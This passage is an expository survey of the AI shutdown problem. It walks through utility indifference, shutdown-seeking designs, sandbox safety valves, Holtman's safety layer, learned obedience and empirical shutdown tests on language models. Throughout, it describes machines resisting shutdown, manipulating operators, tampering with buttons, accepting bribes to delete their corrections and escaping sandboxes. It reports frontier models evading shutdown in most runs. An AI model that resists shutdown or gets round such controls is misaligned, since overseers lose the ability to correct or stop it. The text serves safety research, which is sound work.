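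Carey's faulty machine, which expects 28 points if it keeps running, illustrates the effect. Suppose the button has a 5% chance of being pressed if the machine tries to prevent it, 50% if the machine leaves the button alone, and 95% if the machine tries to get it pressed. The table gives the machine's expected points for each choice.

| Fixed bonus for shutdown | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
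| 10 | 27.1 | 19 | 10.9 |
| 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 30 | 28.1 | 29 | 29.9 |

A fixed reward for shutting down is therefore too small, too large or exactly balanced. Utility indifference aims for exact balance by adjusting the reward to the machine's expectations. A fixed reward can be balanced only by luck, and it stops being balanced as soon as new evidence moves the machine's estimate from 28 to 29.

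Thornley's second theorem shows how rare such a balance is. It also assumes that the machine can compare any two prospects, as any machine that scores outcomes with a single number can. In his example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long run, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. A shutdown bonus worth two facts would balance only four, such as a short run with one fact and a long run with three. In the other 32, the agent would have a reason to prevent or cause a button press. Thornley's own proposal for a safe design drops the assumption that all prospects are comparable.

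The first theorem assumes that tampering takes no time or energy, although in practice it takes both. The third theorem shows that a patient machine will sometimes tamper anyway. For example, if a machine would give up 5 points today to earn 10 tomorrow, and likes a shutdown tomorrow no better than a day with no earnings, it will also give up 5 points today to prevent the shutdown and earn the 10. If a large bonus makes it prefer shutdown, it will make similar sacrifices to get the shutdown button pressed. Designers could build a less patient machine, but it would be less useful for any job that takes planning.

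### What a request changes

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes a machine that nobody has asked to stop. In his version, a person can first request a shutdown, and the machine takes the request into account before it decides what to do about the button. This can change its choice in two ways.

If the machine takes the shutdown request as a warning of disaster, it may come to prefer being off. This reply doesn't deny any of the six assumptions, so the theorem still applies, but it now implies that the machine will help bring about the shutdown the person wants.

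The machine may also care about respecting requests. It would then prefer a history in which it honours a request to one in which it ignores it, even if everything else turned out the same. This contradicts the third assumption, that tampering doesn't matter in itself. According to Thorstad, designers need to train a special aversion to tampering only if the machine is otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who tell it to stop. He cites tests by a team at Google DeepMind in which three leading language models stopped resisting once the researchers explained how to shut down, or why.

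The argument from belief fails in the case of Carey's sign error, because the faulty machine expects the same result from the risky path no matter how many shutdown orders it receives.

Respect for requests works better than a bonus, because it doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of θ. If ignoring a request counted as a loss of 30 points, the faulty machine would stop when asked, and a sound machine would carry on until someone asked. No bonus in Carey's game achieves both. But the loss must still outweigh what the faulty machine expects to gain by carrying on, which might be 54 or 262 points instead of 28 if the error were different. The machine could also switch off its receiver to avoid hearing the request, since carrying on that way is worth 28 points to it and obeying is worth 0. To prevent that, its motivation would have to cover what people want to tell it as well as what they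 have told it, and designers would have to get this part right even though they got another part wrong.

### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) base a design on the excessive bonus. They propose a machine whose only final goal is to be shut down, so the bonus has no other reward to outweigh. To get useful work from the machine, people put obstacles between it and its off switch, then remove them once it has done its tasks.

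In Carey's game, the human could lock the button away and promise to press it after the machine had taken the path she named. If the machine's only goal were to be off, it would gain nothing from the value of either path, so the sign error wouldn't affect its choice. She could name the risky path when θ is 0 and the safe path when θ is 1, for an average of 1.5, slightly better than the 1.45 she gets from a working override with no detour. But she has to specify the task herself, and the machine must not find a quicker way to be switched off.

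Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. Designers could define it as the machine's computing use falling below a threshold, and train the machine by rewarding it whenever it presses a shutdown button. They concede that the machine might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then disconnect the button to keep pressing it.

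Another benefit is that the machine stops acting once it succeeds. A machine with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting, or make a million more to be safe. A machine that has shut down can't take further precautions. It could take them beforehand, but Goldstein and Robinson think it would usually do better to just try to shut down than to fight people first.

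The third benefit is that the off switch can act as a tripwire. Designers who fear that a machine will learn to hack could keep the switch in a safe with a cryptographic lock. If the machine did learn to hack, its best use of the skill would be to open the safe and shut itself down.

Some versions of the goal would be dangerous. A machine whose goal was a temporary shutdown might first build defences to stop anyone from disabling it permanently while it was off. If training taught it to maximise the number of shutdowns, it would have a reason to keep restarting so that it could shut down again. A machine that counted all its copies as itself might try to destroy every computer that could hold one. These possibilities, which Goldstein and Robinson raise themselves, weaken the claim that shutdown is easy to specify.

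### The risk of manipulation

The main objection, which Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such a machine will manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson distinguish two concerns. The manipulation might harm people, or it might succeed so often that the machine does no useful work. In their example, a machine meant to produce cute animal pictures produces disturbing ones so that people will turn it off.

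They regard this as a problem with the machine's surroundings that designers can correct. The failure is safe because it ends with the machine off, and people can change the arrangements before they start the next version. For example, they could shut down a misbehaving machine slowly, reducing its computing power until it can do almost nothing but delaying the moment they switch it off completely.

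Suppose a machine values a shutdown 10% less for each day it has to wait. If it does a five-day job and people then switch it off, the shutdown is worth 0.59 of its full value. Misbehaving to get a shutdown the next day is worth 0.9, so the machine misbehaves. If misbehaviour instead leads to a shutdown that takes ten days, that shutdown is worth only 0.35, and the machine does the job. But delaying the shutdown works only if the machine is impatient. A machine that didn't mind waiting would value both shutdowns equally and choose whichever was more certain.

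The claim that the failure is safe also depends on what the machine does to get attention. Disturbing pictures do little damage. A machine that controlled a power station could alarm people more effectively, but the harm would be done before they pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson reply that a decisive objection would have to show that designers can't create suitable surroundings. They accept that this might be true for superintelligent machines but doubt that anyone could easily show it. That is a reasonable defence of further research, but a guarantee would need evidence that the surroundings will work.

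They also suggest using shutdown-seeking machines only during development. Engineers could test their methods on machines that were unlikely to harm anyone, then build machines with other goals for practical use. This avoids manipulation of the public, but the machines people used would not have the tripwire.

A machine rewarded for shutting down may also resist being given a new goal, because the new goal would make it less likely to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson accept this and argue that their approach can be safe even if the machine resists such changes.

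### Shutdown as a safety valve

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) also gives the machine a useful task but ranks it below shutdown, so the machine works on the task only if it can't get itself switched off. Because shutdown always comes first, designers don't have to guess how many points the task might seem to offer.

He imagines two *sandboxes*, closed computing environments, one inside the other. The machine starts in the inner one, which designers make just strong enough that an escape would begin to worry them. They make the outer one as strong as they can and put a simple, fast shutdown button in the space between the two. A machine of modest ability stays in the inner sandbox and does its task, while a more capable one breaks out, finds the button and switches itself off.

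Any dangerous ability should also let the machine open the inner sandbox. For example, designers worried about unrestricted internet access could set up a public web page that triggers a shutdown when the machine visits it, and tell the machine the address. Unlike an ordinary off switch, this does not require anyone to notice the danger first or be willing to give up a profitable system.

Conitzer answers the manipulation objection by arguing that a machine able to manipulate people should already have found a way out of the inner sandbox. If it hasn't, the sandbox is too strong. Designers could add puzzles about what other people believe and want, which would open the sandbox when solved and be easier than manipulating a real person. The web page might also help, because a machine that could talk someone into something dangerous could probably talk them into visiting it. He admits that designers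 may misjudge some of this. For example, a machine could be good at persuasion but bad at puzzles.

The design could also cause problems in ordinary use. The machine might spend its time trying to escape instead of working, although Conitzer thinks designers can ensure that it soon does better by giving up. If earlier training had taught it to complete every task it was given, it might postpone the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task. People might also come to depend on a machine that worked well for years and then one day reached the button. He therefore recommends exits that a machine either finds at once or never finds.

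Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level that is enough to escape from the inner sandbox, and four things must hold:

- Any machine at or above the lower level can escape.
- People test a machine between the two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That machine does escape, and presses the button immediately.
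- People then stop building stronger machines.

If all four hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous machine. The proof is short because the assumptions are so strong, and Conitzer presents it to show how hard a foolproof arrangement would be. The second assumption fails if ability jumps too far from one machine to the next. The third fails if training has given the machine a different goal from the one its designers intended, so the valve still works only if part of the machine's motivation is right. The fourth depends on people, who may respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until the machine goes back to work.

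## Compensating the machine for what shutdown costs it

*Utility indifference* replaces the fixed shutdown bonus with one that the machine recalculates as its expectations change. When the machine shuts down, it receives the reward it would have expected from continuing, so it should have no reason to prevent or cause a press of the button. Designers don't need to know which error they made in the reward function, because the machine calculates the compensation from that same function.

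### Armstrong's explosives

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person ready to blow up a machine at the first hint of defection. A machine that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives or the person. If it valued an explosion as highly as a successful defection, taking control would only complicate its plan. But designers can't set the value of an explosion by hand unless they know how much the machine values defection, and if they knew that, they could simply make defection worthless to it.

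Armstrong's solution uses a random event, such as a quantum measurement. Suppose that pressing the detonator starts a measurement that sets off the explosives in all but one case in a million. For each possible history up to the measurement, the designers adjust the machine's utility function, u, in the worlds where the explosives go off. They subtract the average utility of those worlds and add the average utility of the worlds where the explosives fail:

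v = u − U(explosion) + U(failure)

If the machine expects 28 points when the explosives fail and 0 when they go off, an explosion is now worth 0 − 0 + 28 = 28. The machine values a press as if the explosives would fail, so it gains nothing by stopping the person.

The event should be random so that its probability stays constant. Otherwise, the machine might also work out in advance that the explosives cannot fail, and the formula would then require the average utility of a set of impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also warned that a machine able to improve itself might keep the adjustment but undermine its purpose, for instance by raising the value of defection in worlds where the measurement never takes place.

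### The formula for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a button that people decide whether to press, a decision the machine can influence. They combined two utility functions. U_N is the normal one, which may contain errors, and U_S rates how well the machine shuts down. If the machine's first action is a, its combined utility is

- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a), if someone presses it

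The correction is

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first term gives the machine the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so that it has no reason to seek a press. Once someone has pressed the button, later actions can't change f(a), so the machine maximizes U_S by shutting down.

To find out how the machine acts before a press, let p be the probability of a press after action a. The expected combined utility is

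E[U; a] = (1 − p) × E[U_N | not pressed; a] + p × (E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a))

When we substitute the formula for f(a), the two shutdown terms cancel and the last bracket becomes E[U_N | not pressed; a]. Both parts of the sum now contain the same quantity, so

E[U; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a]

The probability p no longer appears, so the machine won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely. It chooses its first action exactly as a machine with the normal utility function would if that machine were certain nobody would press the button.

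### Pressing the button after bad luck

The probability of a press no longer matters to the machine, but the formula still conditions on the button not being pressed, and the machine can influence what that condition implies. Suppose it has two plans. Plan A is worth 10 in normal utility whatever happens. Plan B is worth 16 if a fair coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and it includes a device that presses the shutdown button exactly when the coin lands tails.

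| | Normal utility on heads | Normal utility on tails | True average | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 16 | 2 (button pressed) | 9 | 16 |

Under plan B, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed; B] is 16. If shutting down is worth 0, the correction is also 16, and the machine values tails as highly as heads. It therefore chooses plan B, although plan A is better on average.

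The machine would count plan B as 16 whatever the odds, even if the coin landed heads only once in a thousand tosses and the plan averaged about 2. Soares and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a machine can watch a coin toss worth 5 on average. If it first builds a tiny arm that presses the button on tails, its expected score rises to 10. They compared this to "managing the news", a criticism of decision theories that recommend an action because learning that one had taken it would be good news.

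A machine that can't reach its own shutdown button might commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button. It would also have a reason to remove anything that causes a press after good news. For example, if its operators would shut it down on seeing it obtain something its faulty utility function rates highly, it would gain by changing the operators.

Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows a machine to cause its own shutdown, so he might not object to the device itself. But the harm in this example comes from the machine's choice of plan B, which it makes because it ignores what happens on tails.

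Armstrong's quantum measurement avoids this problem because no device can make the measurement match the coin. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event *unriggable* if the machine's behaviour can't affect its probability. A button press by someone watching the machine is riggable, but a shutdown button is useful only if people can press it in response to what they see.

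Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes an attempt to avoid the condition by having the machine treat the probability of a press as fixed, say at 25%, whatever it does. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The machine takes the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. Because it still treats the chance of a press as 25%, it now calculates that the chance of a strike is also 25%.

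Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the machine look for an action that makes the assumed probability correct, but according to Arbital, there may be no such action. For example, if the machine assumes a 10% chance of a press, it commits to pressing after a strike, which makes the real chance 99%. If it assumes 99%, it commits to pressing after a miss, which makes the real chance 1%. In their full proposal, the machine disregards anything that might cause a press, which may leave it with an inaccurate model of the world.

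### When avoiding the button pays

Carey tested compensation in his game, which has a detour around the button state. The machine still has an override that shuts it down on command. In his simplest version, a machine that shuts down receives the points it would expect to earn by continuing from the button state. The faulty machine, which is unsure of θ, would expect to earn 28 points, so the route through the button state is worth 28 whether or not the human orders a shutdown.

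This removes the machine's original reason for taking the detour, but the machine has no reason to prefer the route through the button state either. Its choice therefore depends on whether the detour itself brings a small loss or a small gain.

If the detour loses the machine a tenth of a point, making the detour worth 27.9, the machine goes through the button state instead. The human can then order the safe path followed by a shutdown, which gives her an average of 0.9. If the detour gains the machine a tenth of a point, making it worth 28.1, the machine takes it. The human then loses 50 whenever the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and no set of orders gives her a positive average.

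Carey considers the second case as realistic as the first, because a machine might find another use for the button's parts or the computing power that runs it. He notes that the same game can describe a machine that removes its own shutdown equipment. Compensation calculated this way therefore also fails to make a machine preserve its shutdown behaviour in the subagents it builds.

A stronger version gives the machine as much value as it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether, including by taking the detour. Both routes are then worth 28.1, so the machine's calculation no longer determines which one it takes. It might take either, perhaps because of something as arbitrary as the order in which its software lists the options.

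If designers let the human break ties, the machine would defer to her in every button state, because shutting down is always an option there and the compensation makes shutdown exactly as good as the best alternative. It would also defer to her whenever its actions could change the probability of a shutdown. A tidying robot whose button worked anywhere in the house would have to let its owner decide about every sheet of paper. Carey points out that this defeats the purpose of giving the machine autonomy, and he leaves the problem unsolved.

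A narrower rule for breaking ties may work better. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, each action includes a decision to accept or refuse any shutdown request, and the machine can refuse without penalty. It scores every action as if it were going to refuse, then adds a small bonus, δ, if it accepts. Suppose going straight to a target is worth 10, and disabling the shutdown signal first reduces this to 9. Going straight to the target and accepting requests is worth 10 + δ, the best score available. The bonus doesn't depend on whether a request arrives, so the machine has no reason to provoke one. The human controls shutdown, and the machine makes all other decisions.

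This rule still assumes that blocking a request carries some penalty, and the paper advises designers to ensure it does. If disabling the signal raised the value of reaching the target to 10.1, the machine would disable it, like Carey's machine with the profitable detour.

### Why the machine lets its off switch decay

In the earlier example of the crane, suppose that writing the stop code takes time worth a tenth of a point in normal utility. Without that code, pressing the shutdown button would lead to an accident worth −1,000 in shutdown utility. Despite its size, this loss gives the machine no reason to write the code, because the correction cancels it.

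| | With stop code | Without stop code |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 10 | 10.1 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 10 | 1,010.1 |
| Total if someone presses | 10 | 10.1 |

The machine leaves out the code because it is a tenth of a point better off without it, even if someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this holds no matter how small the gain in normal utility or how large the loss in shutdown utility.

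Arbital attributes the objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, with the advice "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". The correction subtracts the expected shutdown utility, so anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the machine's compensation. A machine that can rewrite its own code will therefore drop the shutdown function if keeping it takes any effort. If it instead planned as though the compensation would stay fixed, its plans would conflict with its later decisions, which would use different compensation values.

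The problem is hard to separate from the idea. A true maximiser of normal utility would also skip the stop code, so a machine that behaves exactly like one before a press must do the same. Soares and colleagues had originally hoped for a machine that would not only tolerate shutdown but also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. If a storm damages the gardening robot's radio receiver, an indifferent robot has no reason to spend even a minute telling its owner.

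Armstrong and O'Rourke found a related weakness in their own version, which applies the correction when a machine switches reward functions. In their example, a robot hands out wristbands at a concert to people who look old enough to drink, then works at the bar and earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. It loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human check finds a mistake. Giving everyone a wristband earns it 0.99 points per customer on average, compared with about 0.5 for judging by appearance. A correction added between the two jobs cancels the expected points from the bar, so the robot goes back to judging by appearance.

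They admit that a machine could delete this correction without changing its expected reward. They suggest making the correction more stable by cancelling slightly less than all of the later reward. But a machine that keeps a small share of that reward also has a slight preference about when the change happens.

### Holtman's safety layer

The most developed reply is Koen Holtman's 2019 design, described in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020). It adds a safety layer to a machine's existing reward function, which Holtman tests in a simulated car factory. The machine can build ten cars at each time step. Petrol cars are worth 2 points each until people press a button to stop their production, and −2 afterwards, while electric cars are always worth 1. People will press the button after six steps unless the machine lobbies them to press it earlier or later, which means building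 one car fewer in that step. Without the safety layer, the machine lobbies for a delay, and if its lobbying is effective enough, people never press the button during the simulation's 25 steps.

Holtman also simulated a machine with the 2015 correction, and it lobbied too. The simulated machine can predict the press with certainty, so "expected normal utility if nobody presses" is again conditioned on an event with probability zero. This causes the division by zero that Armstrong had warned about. The simulator replaced the undefined figure with zero, which did not offset what the machine lost by shutting down.

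The new correction drops the condition. When someone presses the button, the machine receives a single payment:

f = V_N − V_S

V_N is what a machine with the normal reward function would earn from the time of the press onward, and V_S is what a machine with the shutdown reward function would earn. Both are calculated from the state of the world at the press, after any coin has landed. In the earlier example, V_N is therefore 2 on tails, not 16. Plan B is then worth its true average of 9, so the machine chooses plan A.

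Holtman's simulations confirm this. Each machine could take a gamble that would either double production for one step or reduce it to zero, and could build an arm to press the button after a loss. The machine with the 2015 correction gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. The machine with the new correction refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60%. When it gambled, it still built the arm, because doing so took no resources in that simulation.

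Holtman also treats the reward function as part of the world, where the machine can alter or lose it. In the 2015 model, the utility function was outside the world and safe from change, so the machine had no reason to protect it. Suppose that in Holtman's design V_N is 100 and V_S is 40 when the button is pressed, so the payment is 60 and the machine's total is 100. If the machine had earlier damaged its shutdown goals, it might earn only 10 after the press, judged by the original goals. The payment would still be 60, because V_S is calculated as if those goals were intact, and the total would be 70. The machine therefore has a reason to keep its shutdown goals intact.

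The correction gives the machine no such reason to look after its equipment. A broken actuator lowers both V_S and the machine's actual earnings after a button press, so the correction rises to cover the loss. In one simulation, the machine would not give up a single car to stop a process that was going to disable electric car production. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for each step in which V_S is below a minimum level. With this penalty, the machine gave up the car and also stopped building petrol car lines that it couldn't shut down.

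The penalty does not cover every subagent. One that builds only petrol engines doesn't lower V_S, because the shutdown reward function counts only finished cars. Holtman expects that a capable machine will usually prefer subagents it can stop and redirect, since its own plans may change. That seems plausible for a machine facing an uncertain future, but it is a prediction and not part of the proof.

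### What Holtman proves and assumes

Holtman proves that, before a press, the machine acts exactly like one with the normal reward function plus the penalty, and after a press, exactly like one with the shutdown reward function. The proof has three conditions:

- The machine's chosen action always leaves its reward function intact.
- The rewards themselves don't depend on which reward function the machine holds.
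- The physical world behaves in the same way whichever reward function the machine holds.

While trying to complete the proof, Holtman found that without the third condition, the machine can build a detector that reads its reward function and sabotages electric car production if it finds the shutdown version. The detector never goes off in reality, because the machine holds the combined function. But it does go off in the calculation of V_S, which lowers V_S and increases the compensation. In the simulation, the machine built the detector and then lobbied to have the button pressed earlier so that it would receive the compensation sooner. This is a new form of the problem with the minus sign. Holtman's improved correction calculates V_N and V_S for a machine that holds the combined function throughout, so the detector doesn't go off in the calculation either. The improved proof needs only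 the first condition.

That condition can fail if someone attacks or bribes the machine. In one simulation, an outsider offered it free petrol cars if it deleted the correction. It refused an offer of four cars but accepted six, then lobbied to delay the button press. A 10,000-point penalty for changing its reward function increased the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a larger penalty could lead the machine to devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from unlikely dangers such as meteorites, or to give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

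Whether a machine meets the requirements neither to prevent nor to cause a press also depends on its surroundings. When pressing or disabling the button reduced car production by 1%, the simulated machine left the button alone. When doing so made no difference, the machine was indifferent. When it increased production by 1%, the machine either pressed or disabled the button. This matches Carey's two cases, so a more sophisticated correction has not removed the weakness he found.

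Holtman's answer is to make tampering difficult. For example, a remote centre could keep sending digitally signed permission to continue, and people would "press the button" by stopping the messages. To keep itself running, the machine would have to break the encryption or attack the centre. Engineers can assess a system like this more easily than an entire prior over human values, but their assessment may be wrong if they underestimate the machine's abilities.

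The layer also makes the machine plan badly for a shutdown it can foresee. In one run, it spent the last step before the button press building a faster petrol car line that it never used. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that Holtman's approach has difficulty with a machine that is part of the world it models. The 2019 design places the reward function in that world but leaves the rest of the machine's reasoning outside, where nothing can damage it.

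For a value learner, the main attraction of compensation is that it tolerates errors in the normal reward function. The sign error that makes Carey's faulty machine overvalue the risky path would also affect its compensation, and the two effects would balance. The shutdown reward function, however, has to be right before the machine starts. Holtman regards this as a difficult open problem and suggests a function that rewards the machine for accepting authorised changes to its goals, so that people can specify at shutdown how it should stop. Holtman (2020) develops this in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* into an input terminal through which people can correct a learning machine's goals or force it to switch off. Holtman also identifies a case there in which a machine meets all the formal requirements but still does some lobbying, for other reasons.

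## Relying on a learned reward to include obedience

Bonuses, penalties and compensation all add a term for shutdown to a reward function that designers have chosen. Another approach is to let the machine learn the value of obedience from people. If judges reliably prefer a robot that stops when its owner tells it to, a reward function fitted to their judgements should rate stopping highly, and nobody has to define shutdown or decide how much to reward it. This is appealing because people can recognise obedience more easily than they can define it. But the judgements don't show why obedience was better, so the machine may learn the wrong reason.

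### Two reasons to obey

Suppose developers show judges pairs of recordings of the household robot and ask which action is better. They then look for a reward function that fits the answers. One candidate is an *obedience reward*, which gives points for following the owner's latest order, and for housework when there is no order. Another is a *results reward*, which gives points according to how well things turn out for the owner. A robot with the results reward also obeys most orders, because it believes the owner usually knows what is good for her.

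| Situation | Owner's order | Judges prefer | Obedience reward favours | Results reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is about to shred a tax letter | Stop | Stopping | Stopping | Stopping |
| Robot is vacuuming beside a sleeping baby | Stop | Stopping | Stopping | Stopping |
| Plants are dry | Water them | Watering | Watering | Watering |
| Floor is dirty, nobody is home | None | Cleaning | Cleaning | Cleaning |
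| *New case:* robot is shredding papers it is almost sure are junk | Stop | (no judgement) | Stopping | Carrying on |

Both candidates match all four judgements, because each order was also the best thing to do. They differ in the new case. The robot has read every sheet and puts the probability that the owner needs any of them at 0.1%. Given the owner's error rates from the earlier example, her order to stop raises this to about 1.9%. Shredding is still worth about 9 points, so a robot with the results reward keeps shredding.

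Developers could separate the candidates by including cases where the owner's order is a mistake and the robot knows it. If judges still preferred obedience, that would rule out the results reward. But judges may prefer disobedience in some cases, since few people would want the self-driving car to obey the toddler. The machine would then have to learn which mistaken orders to follow.

The judgements also don't determine how much obedience is worth. Suppose that in every case the judges saw, disobeying would have gained at most 10 points. A reward function that adds 20 points for obedience fits their answers, and so does one that adds 200. The faulty machine in Carey's sign-error game expects 28 points from carrying on, so it would stop if obedience were worth 200 points but not if it were worth 20. The judges could settle this only by considering cases with as much at stake as the emergency.

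### Rewards that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, studied this ambiguity mathematically. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained machine's action is the best one in each state it visited during training. They give the example of CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

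Now suppose the household robot finds itself in an unfamiliar basement. It can switch off, which leads to a *terminal* state that it can never leave. Or it can stay on and reach *recurrent* states, to which it can keep returning. For example, it could patrol the basement forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward for patrolling at every step counts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 times, while the reward for the terminal state counts once. Let V be this discounted number of visits. Shutdown can be the best choice only if

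r(off) ≥ V × r(patrol)

Suppose the learned reward function gives 50 for being off and 3 for patrolling. The robot switches off, because 50 is more than the total of 30 it would get from patrolling. If we swap the two rewards, it stays on, because patrolling would total 500 and being off would give only 3. The swapped function fits the training data equally well, because the robot visited neither state during training.

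The same swap doesn't always turn a robot that stays on into one that switches off. If the reward is 3 for being off and 4 for patrolling, the robot compares 3 with 40 and stays on. After the swap, it compares 4 with 30 and still stays on. So every reward function that favours shutdown has a partner that favours staying on, but some that favour staying on have no partner that favours shutdown.

If the robot can reach n recurrent states with V above 1, each compatible reward function that favours shutdown can be turned into n others that avoid it, by swapping the terminal state's reward with that of each recurrent state. No two of these swaps produce the same function. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions lead the robot to avoid shutdown. This share is at least half when n is 1 and at least 90% when n is 9. More states qualify as γ approaches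 1. For a charging dock that the robot visits every 20 steps, V is about 0.15 when γ is 0.9 and about 4.5 when γ is 0.99.

In this model, earlier obedience training doesn't constrain the reward for being switched off in the basement, however often the judges approved of stopping when the robot was in the study. An order from the owner wouldn't help, because it would only be one more feature of a state the robot had never visited.

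The result depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar list. The machine learns a reward function as its goal, and training selects that function at random from the compatible set. The numbers of states and actions are finite, γ is high, and no reward is negative. (With negative rewards, repeated visits would add up to a larger loss, which could make shutdown attractive.) The machine also can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. A robot that could climb the stairs back to the study would violate this last assumption.

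### How trained systems generalise

Thorstad objects to the assumption that training selects a reward function at random. His example is finding someone's pet albino snake unattended, when you could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. If learning worked as the theorem assumes, each extra option would make you less likely to walk away. But someone who has learned not to steal doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal an albino snake.

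He argues that leading AI systems also learn general features of situations, such as theft and danger, and apply them to new cases. So a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, a system that has learned to honour shutdown requests may well honour one in an unfamiliar place, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

This is a strong objection to treating n/(n + 1) as a probability. Suppose one reward function favours shutdown and has nine partners, but training is 99 times as likely to produce it as any one of them. The machine's chance of avoiding shutdown is then 9/108, or about 8%, instead of 90%. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among the assumptions they want future work to relax or investigate.

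But the objection doesn't remove the ambiguity in the table of judgements. The CoinRun agent generalised systematically, as Thorstad would expect, but from the wrong feature. A household robot could likewise learn from the four judgements to do whatever turns out well for its owner. That is a sensible general lesson, but it leads the robot to ignore her when it is confident that she is wrong. Designers need to know which lesson the robot has learned, and they can't tell from its behaviour in the first four cases.

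Thorstad accepts that systems sometimes perform badly outside their training. He also thinks it is reasonable to worry that current training includes few shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and to add more of both. This would probably make obedience more common, but developers would still have to find out how far that obedience extended.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Tests on language models can provide some evidence about whether training for general helpfulness also produces obedience to an order to stop, because developers train these models partly on learned rewards. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training favours the answers that the second model scores highly. The resulting language model doesn't keep an explicit set of probabilities over reward functions, so it isn't a value learner in the formal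 sense, and tests on it can't confirm or refute the theorems about value learners.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish tested thirteen models in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). According to Thorstad, each model worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, the researchers told the model that using the command again would shut it down. They counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

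The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its current task reduced the rate to 67%. Telling it that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Thorstad thinks these results provide little support for predictions of catastrophe. The task involved no serious harm, the study used only one kind of task, and most of the resistance that remained when models were told to comply came from a single model. He also points out that without such an instruction, the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Those are good reasons not to generalise from the 88% to 95% figure, but a single exception such as Grok 4 still matters for a guarantee.

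In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the role of the instructions. They built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times in each condition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately took the step that would shut it down. A model that looked at its files first and then took that step counted as a failure.

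| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown will interrupt the task (no advance instruction) | 7% |
| Same, with an advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, with clear priority for shutdown and an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

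In the last three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, in 500 runs each. Gemini may have hesitated because it was unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. It considered this question in its written reasoning in 33% of its failures without an advance instruction to allow shutdown, and in 89% of the fewer failures that remained with one.

Google DeepMind concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. The results support this well, since a warning of replacement made no difference once the priorities were clear. But the practical problem remains, because a machine that stays on to finish its maths has the same instrumental reason to resist shutdown as the pile-clearing robot, and an operator in an emergency may not have given it the right instruction beforehand.

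The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. In their setup, the clarified instructions from the earlier maths tests worked less well than their own. Even perfect results don't rule out failures. If each run is independent, 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests.

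### Results on newer models

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a shutdown request into records of unfinished tasks and asked each model to respond. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding assistants. They used 50 tasks or conversations from each source, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests across the seven models.

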